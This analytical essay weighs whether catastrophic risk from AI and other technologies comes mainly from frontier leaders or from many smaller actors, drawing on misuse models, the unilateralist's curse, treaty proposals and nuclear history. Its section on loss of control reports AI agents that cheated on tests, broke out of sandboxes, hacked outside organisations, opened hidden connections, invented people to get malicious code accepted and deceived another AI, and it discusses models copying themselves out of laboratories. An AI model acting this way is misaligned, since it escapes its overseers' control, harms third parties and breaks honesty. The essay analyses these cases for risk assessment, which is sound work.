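Suppose a catastrophe caused by a leader would kill a billion people, and one caused by any of the others would kill a million. The two leaders would then cause an average of 20 million deaths a year, and the hundred others 50,000. The others are together more than twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, but the leaders' expected harm is 400 times as great. If everyone could release the same contagious pathogen, each catastrophe would do equal harm, and the hundred others' expected harm would be two and a half times the leaders'.

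The lower the threshold for calling an incident a catastrophe, the more important the number of actors seems relative to their power. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the threshold in the Californian law SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of property damage. Many small groups might be able to kill 60 people, but far fewer could kill 60 million.

AI can change the number of attackers, how many attempts they make, their chance of success and the damage they do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, each with separate estimates for these four factors. In seven of the nine, the AI of the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase across the models, so counting only new attackers would have missed much of it. The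 estimates came from experts and simulated experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Past terrorism shows that an outcome with only a tiny chance in any single attack can have a substantial chance across thousands of attacks. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Leaving out the attacks of 11 September 2001, they estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack of that size during the period.

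*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses an estimate that a biological or chemical terrorist attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. Each tenfold increase in deaths per attack therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before, so most expected deaths come from the rarest attacks. Extending this pattern to attacks that kill billions gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million from bioterrorism and 0.5 in a million from biological warfare. These figures are too rough to show whether terrorist groups or states are more dangerous, because no biological attack has killed close to that many people.

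Their history of state biological weapons programmes is firmer evidence that the danger isn't confined to superpowers. It lists eleven states that had them in the twentieth century, including Hungary, Iraq, Poland and South Africa.

### Groups instead of states

For some dangers, the relevant actors are individuals rather than states. Sotos put the number of actors who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a future genetic technique, he used the number of people who had published at least five papers on such techniques from 2008 to 2015, which was almost 180,000. If each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation, the median time until someone did would be less than four years. This isn't a forecast, because nobody knows of a technique that would give them all this power. But if one appeared, the count would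 include individual biologists in places like Boston and leave out governments that had no biologists.

Publishing a model probably adds more groups than states to the count of actors. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long other actors take to find a substitute for a withheld model. Under its baseline assumptions, a well-resourced adversary takes just over a year on average, with a 61 percent chance of finding one within a year. A petty criminal with no other source may never find one. Publication therefore helps the criminal far more than the adversary. It also helps defenders, who take almost a year and a half on average to find a substitute. More defenders could offset some of the harm, particularly in software.

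States still matter as places where groups operate. Kempkey and her co-authors cite data showing that 98 percent of terrorism deaths occur in countries in conflict. Most of those deaths come from local violence far below the scale of a catastrophe, but people also learn practical skills in wars that they couldn't easily get from an AI model. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, and some of their members reportedly went to Ukraine for drone training. So far, groups like these have learned practical skills in war zones, not how to use advanced AI.

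### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. His main example is an imagined history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard couldn't keep it secret for long, because other physicists would make the same discovery. A government could ban nuclear research, but people would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Eventually, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities.

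Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks this was luck, and that a future technology might not have such an obstacle. He hypothesises that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

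A technology can be harder to use and still pose a catastrophic risk if a single use does more damage. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that kills billions, one success would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom also describes a danger that needs very few actors. If a nuclear first strike became safe and profitable, the governments able to launch one would have ordinary reasons to do it. Two such governments could be more dangerous than thousands of people if only one person in a million wants to attack.

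The thought experiment shows that a sufficiently easy and destructive technology would be disastrous even if almost everyone were peaceful, but not that such a technology is possible or that AI will provide it. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he hasn't seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. Clauset and Woodard's data give him some support, since the overall pattern in the deadliness of terrorist attacks persisted for 40 years. But the data end in 2007, and a steady trend is weak evidence about the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

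### The unilateralist's curse

Adding actors can increase risk even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who can each take some action alone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each wants to act only if it would do more good than harm, but their judgements contain random errors. Since any one of them can act, the outcome depends on the most optimistic agent's judgement.

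Let *V* be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent's estimate is *V* plus an error, and *p* is the chance that a harmful action looks good to any given agent. The chance that at least one of *N* agents takes the action is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16 percent. The chance that at least one agent takes the action is then about 50 percent with four agents and 97 percent with twenty.

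AI developers could face this problem when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. One might believe that a model would help defenders more than attackers, while nineteen others disagree. The developers could all be in the same country, since a tenth laboratory in California adds as much to this risk as one in Paris if both have the same model and equally unreliable judgement.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the agents share the same aim and make independent errors. Companies that want profit or prestige may be more inclined to publish than the model assumes. If they all rely on the same flawed safety test, consulting each other won't help much. When errors are independent, the agents can share information, accept a majority vote or demand stronger evidence before acting. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on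 guidelines, instead of letting each laboratory decide for itself.

Deferring to others has costs too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg accept that people who defied the majority have often done good, and that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to defer. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes that objection further. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that existing institutions often control the problem. Drug companies, for instance, have to test a promising molecule many times before they can sell it. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, weakly regulated activities and rare but extreme harms, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

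The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one actor can block a good action. If an AI agreement needs every state's consent, each extra state makes it more likely that one will wrongly refuse. Including more states can close gaps in an agreement, but it can also make the agreement harder to reach.

### When spread matters more than leadership

The expected harm from all other actors combined is most likely to exceed that from the AI leaders when an attack needs only a fixed level of capability, many groups can meet its other requirements, and one success can do worldwide damage. An attack with a contagious pathogen would meet these conditions if laboratory work, which still stops most beginners, became much easier.

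It is less clear that having more actors raises the catastrophic risk from cyberattacks, because a hundred thefts would not cause a society to collapse. The number of actors would matter more if many groups could disable essential services for weeks, or if one group could do so through a supplier those services share.

Actors at the frontier matter more when the harm requires the strongest model or enormous compute, or when they have strong incentives to take a catastrophic risk. A race between just two of them for a decisive military advantage could meet all these conditions. They also matter more if defences improve faster than dangerous abilities spread, because each newcomer's chance of causing a catastrophe then falls as the number of newcomers grows. If that chance halves each time their number doubles, the total risk stays about the same.

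The other actors account for a growing share of the risk as a dangerous ability becomes cheaper to acquire. On the illustrative figures, they pose more risk than the leaders once about 40 of them have it, provided that they can do as much harm as the leaders and nobody has found a good defence by then.

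## Whether loss of control can begin outside the leading laboratories

Premise 4 of the marginality claim is that loss of control can begin only at the frontier. The argument for it has three steps:

1. An AI system that escapes its operators causes a catastrophe only if it can overcome the people and other AI systems that try to stop it.
2. The first system able to do that will probably be one of the most capable in the world.
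3. Later and weaker systems will face stronger defenders, who will stop them.

Step 1 seems right, because a model that copies itself to a rented server can do little if the server's owner notices and switches it off. Step 2 is plausible too, but it concerns only the first catastrophic escape. The claim that later developers are harmless depends on step 3, which assumes that defences keep improving and that the leaders stay ahead.

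People who see a race between the leaders as the main danger rely mostly on step 2. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They think only states with their own laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build the first such system, which means the United States with its allies, and perhaps China.

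Supporters of such a race expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that it would do this only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because rivals would otherwise keep up. In theory, people are also most likely to lose control when abilities grow that fast. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner's survival, and competition would push the owner to build it before anyone knew how to control it. If this is right, a state outside the race adds little to the risk of losing control, however badly it behaves.

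### Incidents so far

AI systems have already acted against their operators' intentions, though none has caused a catastrophe. The best-documented cases became public in 2026.

| Developer of the model | Who was running it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A team backed by Alibaba (China) | The same team | An agent tried to mine cryptocurrency during training |
| OpenAI (United States) | OpenAI | Models escaped a test and hacked another company |
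| Anthropic (United States) | Anthropic, with a testing partner | Models broke into the systems of three organisations |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (United States) | AISI (Britain) | Agents targeted real people and organisations |
| Moonshot (China) | Frontier Security (United States) | A model got out of a test environment but attacked nobody |

The OpenAI case was the most serious. In July, the company was testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards, when the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Observers called it the first real-world case of loss of control, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*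 (Booth, 2026), but the immediate consequences were limited.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes for the incident: training had rewarded some cheating, the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and they found ways to share information without permission. These causes could also arise away from the frontier, since any developer that rewards agents for solving hard problems could teach them to cheat. But the scale of the attack did depend on being at the frontier, because the model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model and the agents that did most of the damage used an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

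Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta has reported similar behaviour by its models.

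In the British case, the operator and the developers were in different countries. AISI ran 122 tests on seven models, with internet access and without the developers' usual filters. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a software project to accept malicious code, but a volunteer maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. It also couldn't tell how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

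The two Chinese cases show that a model needn't be the world's best to do something its operators didn't want. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that ROME, an Alibaba-backed agent, opened a hidden connection from its closed system to the internet before alarms went off and the team stopped it. Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment that Frontier Security had set up with free software from AISI. Insurance Journal (2026) adds that the model didn't go on to attack other companies. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

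Minor incidents are much more common. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched public sources for AI systems that covertly pursued aims their users didn't share. They found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Common Dreams (2026). In one, Anthropic's Claude Code got Google's Gemini to transcribe a video by pretending the user had a hearing impairment. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) cites a British-funded observatory that counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. Some of that increase may reflect greater attention after OpenAI's disclosure, and the count includes systems that merely lied or ignored instructions.

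None of the five main cases involved a developer in Russia, Iran or North Korea. That is weak evidence about how well developers in these countries control AI, because they build few advanced agents and would have little reason to publicise a failure.

### Less careful developers

A late developer could reach a dangerous level of ability with weaker safeguards than the leaders had. If AI systems become uncontrollable at some fixed level of ability, a country that reaches it five years after the leaders faces the same technical problem, perhaps with fewer safety researchers and no outside inspection.

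The leading laboratories may not be much more careful, though. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant it was. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarms led it to investigate. One of the world's best-funded laboratories missed the signs for weeks, so being at the frontier doesn't guarantee care. Katzke and Futerman would expect this, because a leader in a close race has more reason to hurry than a developer with no chance of winning.

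The difference may be larger after something goes wrong. OpenAI isolated the research model's weights, delayed some training runs and used more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. A small developer might lack the staff or computing power to do the same, and a secret military programme might not tell anyone else that its system had escaped.

Latecomers also have an advantage, because they can use safety methods that the leaders have worked out. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that both countries publish their latest research on controlling AI and on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The think tank sees some benefit for the United States even if China publishes nothing in return, since Chinese companies could build the methods into their open-weight models. A follower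 that adopted them could be safer than the first developer was. This depends on the leaders solving the problem and publishing the solution, and on followers accepting any added expense or loss of performance.

### Copies of a leader's model

A state that can't build a dangerous system could still lose control of one it had stolen or downloaded. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, argues that this would matter most if AI agents learned to improve AI systems quickly, with little compute and little human help. A thief could then build something stronger than the stolen model without a large team of experts. A model might also copy itself out of a laboratory, obtain money and computing power, and improve itself for months or years before it became dangerous.

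Until now, leading developers have been able to assume that a stolen model would gradually fall behind the frontier. That assumption fails if models can rapidly improve themselves with few resources. The researchers are very uncertain whether this will ever happen. They still want developers to have security that can stop both well-funded hackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the weights, and they warn that the strongest defences would take years to build.

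A defender of premise 4 can reply that such an escape would still begin at the frontier, where someone trained the model and failed to guard it. That is true if the model was stolen, and it is a good reason to spend money on security at the leading laboratories. The reply is less convincing if the model was harmless until someone else retrained it or gave it new tools, because the developer might have tested the original thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

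AISI's tests are a mild example. The developers had trained the models in the United States, but the operator in Britain chose the task, the internet access and the monitoring. AISI says these choices partly enabled what happened. If the Russian or Iranian government ran a strong open-weight model as a hacking agent, it would make these choices itself, probably with less concern for people outside the country.

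Such a government would have far fewer chips than the leading laboratories, so an escaped model would start with fewer copies. It might take over other people's computers, but doing so would make it easier to notice. For models like those of 2026, a catastrophe that begins this way therefore seems much less likely than one that begins at a leading laboratory.

### A sudden cut in the compute needed

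A new training method could also allow a small developer to overtake the leaders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that progress sometimes comes in jumps in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that an approach other than today's deep learning could need far less compute and might arrive with little warning.

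One such jump wouldn't be enough for most countries. A developer with a hundredth of a leader's compute would need a hundredfold improvement to match it, which is more than two advances the size of the transformer. It would also have to keep those advances secret, because a leader that learned of them could apply them with a hundred times as many chips. Large advances have usually taken a lot of compute to develop and test, so a secret breakthrough in a laboratory with little compute is even less likely.

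This reply assumes that the leaders have time to respond. If the new method produced an uncontrollable system on the first attempt, the leaders' ability to build a better one a month later would hardly matter. The chance of this seems small, but nobody has a good way to estimate it.

### If the leaders stop

The leaders might slow down because they fear losing control. By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to pace the development of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. The same objection applies to a joint American and Chinese pause, since developers elsewhere might not stop.

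Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years and would then be at the frontier, whatever country it was in.

The six-month figure fits the measured lag of Chinese open-weight models. The estimate of a couple of years is less certain, because followers' costs would fall more slowly if the leaders stopped inventing new methods. A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' budget would need roughly ln(100) / ln(*g*) years to match what the leaders can build today, where *g* is the factor by which costs fall each year, so a slower fall in costs would lengthen the lag.

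| What happens during the pause | Yearly fall in cost | Time to match the leaders' last models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and methods improve as fast as before | 15-fold | 1.7 years |
| Hardware improves as before, methods much more slowly | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5-fold | 11.4 years |

A follower could shorten these times by spending more. With a tenth of the leaders' budget, it would wait less than six years even if only hardware improved. But a follower that matched the leaders' last models wouldn't necessarily have a dangerous one. If only more capable models were dangerous, the follower would have to develop them without anyone to copy. The first to try would probably be in a mid-tier state such as France or the United Arab Emirates, because Russia, Iran and North Korea would still have trouble getting chips.

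Premise 4 is therefore least reliable when governance of the leading companies succeeds. While OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies keep building stronger models, other developers remain far behind the most dangerous systems. Once those companies stop, more developers get close to their level each year.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that they want every country to join, because they think a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The treaty's restrictions on AI development would last until researchers knew how to build a superintelligence safely, which could take decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

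| Activity | Limit in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Any training above 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. Training Switzerland's Apertus took about six times the compute that the draft would allow for a new model. A government that wanted to run Kimi K3 on 35 H100s would have to declare the chips to inspectors but could still use the model.

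The researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low because a mistake could be irreversible. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. At 40 percent of their top speed, the chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. A large illegal run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be very slow.

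Better methods would undermine all of these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, inspectors would have to monitor groups of about five chips after one year, and single chips after about two and a half years, to keep the same assurance. Eventually, ordinary home computers could become dangerous. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. The researchers say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They think monitoring this research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

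The United States and China would run the system at first, each with a veto. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually act to disrupt the project. MIRI's researchers agree with much of premise 1. They expect the two countries to be powerful enough to bring in or restrain everyone else, but don't think the two can protect themselves by restraining only their own companies.

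Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the draft and that a country could run a secret project. Their case also depends on how likely a superintelligence is to escape control. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might prefer to keep the benefits of stronger AI, and would then see less reason to restrict a small country that was years behind.

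### Using leading systems to contain later ones

A third group hopes that the leaders will build well-aligned systems first and use them to protect the world from later ones. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called part of this strategy "defensive deployment" in a 2022 essay, *Racing through a minefield*. Careful developers would hold back a system until they thought it was safe, then deploy it quickly to help defend against less careful developers' systems. OpenAI made a narrower version of the argument after the Hugging Face attack. It said strong models could help security teams find and repair weaknesses before attackers found them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

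If this strategy works, step 3 of the argument for premise 4 holds. Invented figures can illustrate how well it would have to work. Suppose the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing control when they first reach a dangerous level, and that any loss at that point would be catastrophic. If they keep control, ten later developers reach the same level, each with a 20 percent chance of losing control. The leaders' systems then try to stop any system that escapes.

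| Chance of stopping each escaped system | Chance of a catastrophe from the later developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 2% |

With a 90 percent success rate, the later developers still pose more risk than the leaders did, but at 99 percent the leaders account for most of the risk. The calculation treats the ten cases as independent, although one gap in the defences could let several systems through.

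Scher and colleagues doubt that containment would be reliable, because defences may come too late or, perhaps against biological weapons, may never be good enough. Containment also requires at least one aligned system for defence, and MIRI's researchers don't expect anyone to know how to build one in time. If the leaders deployed a misaligned system instead, it would cause a catastrophe itself.

Defenders also need access to the strong models. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that unequal access already makes software harder to secure. A leading developer that keeps its best model secret for safety may leave hospitals and power companies with a weaker one, so the gap between the frontier and a late developer overstates how well most potential victims could defend themselves.

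### First at the frontier, or only there

The evidence supports a modest version of premise 4, that loss of control is most likely to become catastrophic first at the frontier. The leading companies have the strongest models, the most compute to run them and commercial reasons to hurry. In the next few years, a state far from the frontier will mostly run models that others have built. If one of those models escapes, someone else will usually have a stronger one to use against it.

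The claim that loss of control can begin only at the frontier is true only if the leading laboratories keep advancing, keep control of what they build and protect everyone else from later systems. Nobody has shown that they can maintain that control or provide that protection, and many people who worry about loss of control want them to stop advancing.

The meaning of "frontier" can also shift unnoticed. If it means the most capable systems wherever they are, it is nearly true that the first catastrophic loss of control will begin there. But after a long enough pause by the United States and China, those systems could be in Paris or Abu Dhabi. The marginality claim depends on "frontier" meaning those two countries, which is accurate only while they stay ahead.

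For now, people who mainly fear loss of control have good reason to focus on American and Chinese laboratories, and little reason to worry about one in Iran. A lasting halt would give them reason to worry first about mid-tier states that can buy chips and later, if methods kept improving, about countries with only a few thousand chips.

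## What the nuclear age shows about superpowers and newcomers

Both sides of the argument over AI appeal to nuclear history. Washington and Moscow built most of the world's nuclear weapons and negotiated most of the limits on them, and Kissinger and Allison take this as a model for the United States and China. But seven other countries have nuclear weapons, and a war between two of them could cause hunger far beyond their borders.

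### Who has the warheads

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, according to the latest update of *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025).

| Country | First nuclear test | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
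| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |
| Israel | None confirmed | 90 |

Russia and the United States have 86 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, or 83 percent excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. In 1986, nearly all of the world's roughly 70,300 warheads were American or Soviet.

The two countries have an even larger share of the weapons ready for use at short notice. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Analysts think India and Pakistan store almost all their warheads separately from their missiles. A false alarm is less dangerous in a country where soldiers would have to fetch the warheads before launching them.

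### Two near misses

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet navy had also sent four submarines, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make one of the submarines, B-59, surface.

The National Security Archive (2022) has reconstructed what happened when the submarine surfaced. By one officer's account, American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and fired their cannons close to it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had started. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below immediately. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who was still outside, saw that the Americans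 were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Some of this is uncertain because the men who described Savitsky's order weren't beside him when he gave it, and Arkhipov's only public account leaves out his own role. Nobody knows whether one nuclear torpedo would have led to a wider nuclear war.

Cuba, which had no nuclear weapons of its own, also made the 1962 missile crisis more dangerous. Its leader, Fidel Castro, in effect urged the Soviet Union to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded the island.

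The other near miss was a false alarm. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. Software that simulated an attack had somehow reached the live display. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. The alarm went no further because radar stations detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

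Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. The Pentagon blamed the June ones on a faulty 46-cent chip, which replaced some of the zeros in a count of incoming missiles with twos. During one of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, an aide woke the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he heard that other warning systems had detected nothing. The 2012 account dates the aide's call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

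A better-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, was probably less dangerous. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported that the alarm was false, and many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war. A post on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) praises his judgement but points out that at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm. Soviet forces would also have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

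No state that acquired nuclear weapons after the superpowers has used them in war. The only country that has is the United States, which built them first and used them against Japan in 1945.

The absence of nuclear war is compatible with substantial risk from both the superpowers and the seven later nuclear states, so it can't show which group is more dangerous. The later seven have had the bomb for a combined 337 years, counting India from 1998 and Israel from 1967. If each had a 0.9 percent chance of starting a nuclear war every year, the seven together would pose a risk of about 6 percent a year, but there would still be a 5 percent chance of no such war in all that time. By the same method, the peace between Washington and Moscow since 1949 is compatible with a yearly risk of almost 4 percent.

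### How many people a nuclear war could starve

A nuclear war could kill people in countries that had no part in it. Smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would die in wars of different sizes.

| War | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Starved within about two years |
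|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The smallest war uses less than 1 percent of the world's warheads and has about a three-hundredth of the explosive power of the largest, but it causes about a twentieth as many deaths.

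India and Pakistan couldn't fight the 500-weapon war today, because they have only about 360 warheads between them. Most estimates also put the yields of their weapons well below 100 kilotons. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for the US Congress, a country is more likely to use around half its arsenal. For India and Pakistan that is about 180 weapons, so the first two rows of the table are the most realistic. The figure for a war between the United States and Russia may also be too high, since the National Academies suggest 2,000 warheads for a large war, fewer than half as many as the modellers assumed.

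If the table is right, the largest war would kill 6 to 20 times as many people as the two smallest. An Indian–Pakistani nuclear war would therefore have to be 6 to 20 times as likely for its expected harm to be equal. That is possible, given how often the two countries have fought.

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there, as Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. University researchers generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons doubt it. The National Academies found large uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the famine.

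Deaths would also depend on what countries at peace did. In the smallest war, the modellers expect production of the main crops to fall by about 7 percent, which would leave enough food for everyone if countries shared it evenly. Much of the famine predicted for that war comes from the assumption that exporters would keep their food at home. Countries with no nuclear weapons could therefore save many lives by continuing to trade food.

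### India, Pakistan and the Khan network

Nuclear weapons haven't stopped India and Pakistan from fighting. In 1999, a year after both countries tested bombs, they fought a war around Kargil in Kashmir that killed at least about a thousand soldiers. They fought again for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

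Attacks on bases that house nuclear forces are dangerous even with conventional weapons, because a government that fears losing those forces has a reason to use them while it still can. SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three in 2024, and at least four of them involved a nuclear-armed state.

Pakistan also became a source of nuclear technology for other countries. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company and took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He used the designs to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with the help of suppliers and middlemen in places such as Malaysia, Dubai and Switzerland. Libya also got a bomb design, apparently one that Pakistan had received from China. How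 much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed. The network collapsed after Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003.

The Khan network is strong evidence against the view that only the leaders matter. Khan didn't need permission from Washington or Moscow, and a treaty limiting their arsenals would not have stopped him. But his customers bought drawings and parts, not bombs. Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003, and North Korea made its first bombs from plutonium it had produced itself.

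### Waltz and Sagan

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether newcomers make nuclear war more likely. In a 1981 paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread could make relations between states steadier. He reasoned that governments want to survive and that no prize is worth the risk of losing several cities, so even a few warheads that survived a first strike would deter an attacker. He expected weak governments to be especially careful because they could easily lose everything.

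Scott Sagan replied that the military organisations that look after nuclear weapons follow rigid routines, pursue their own interests and hide their mistakes. He worried particularly about new nuclear states, because the armed forces run some of them, officers may want to attack a rival before it has a bomb, and poor countries may not be able to afford secure storage or safe designs.

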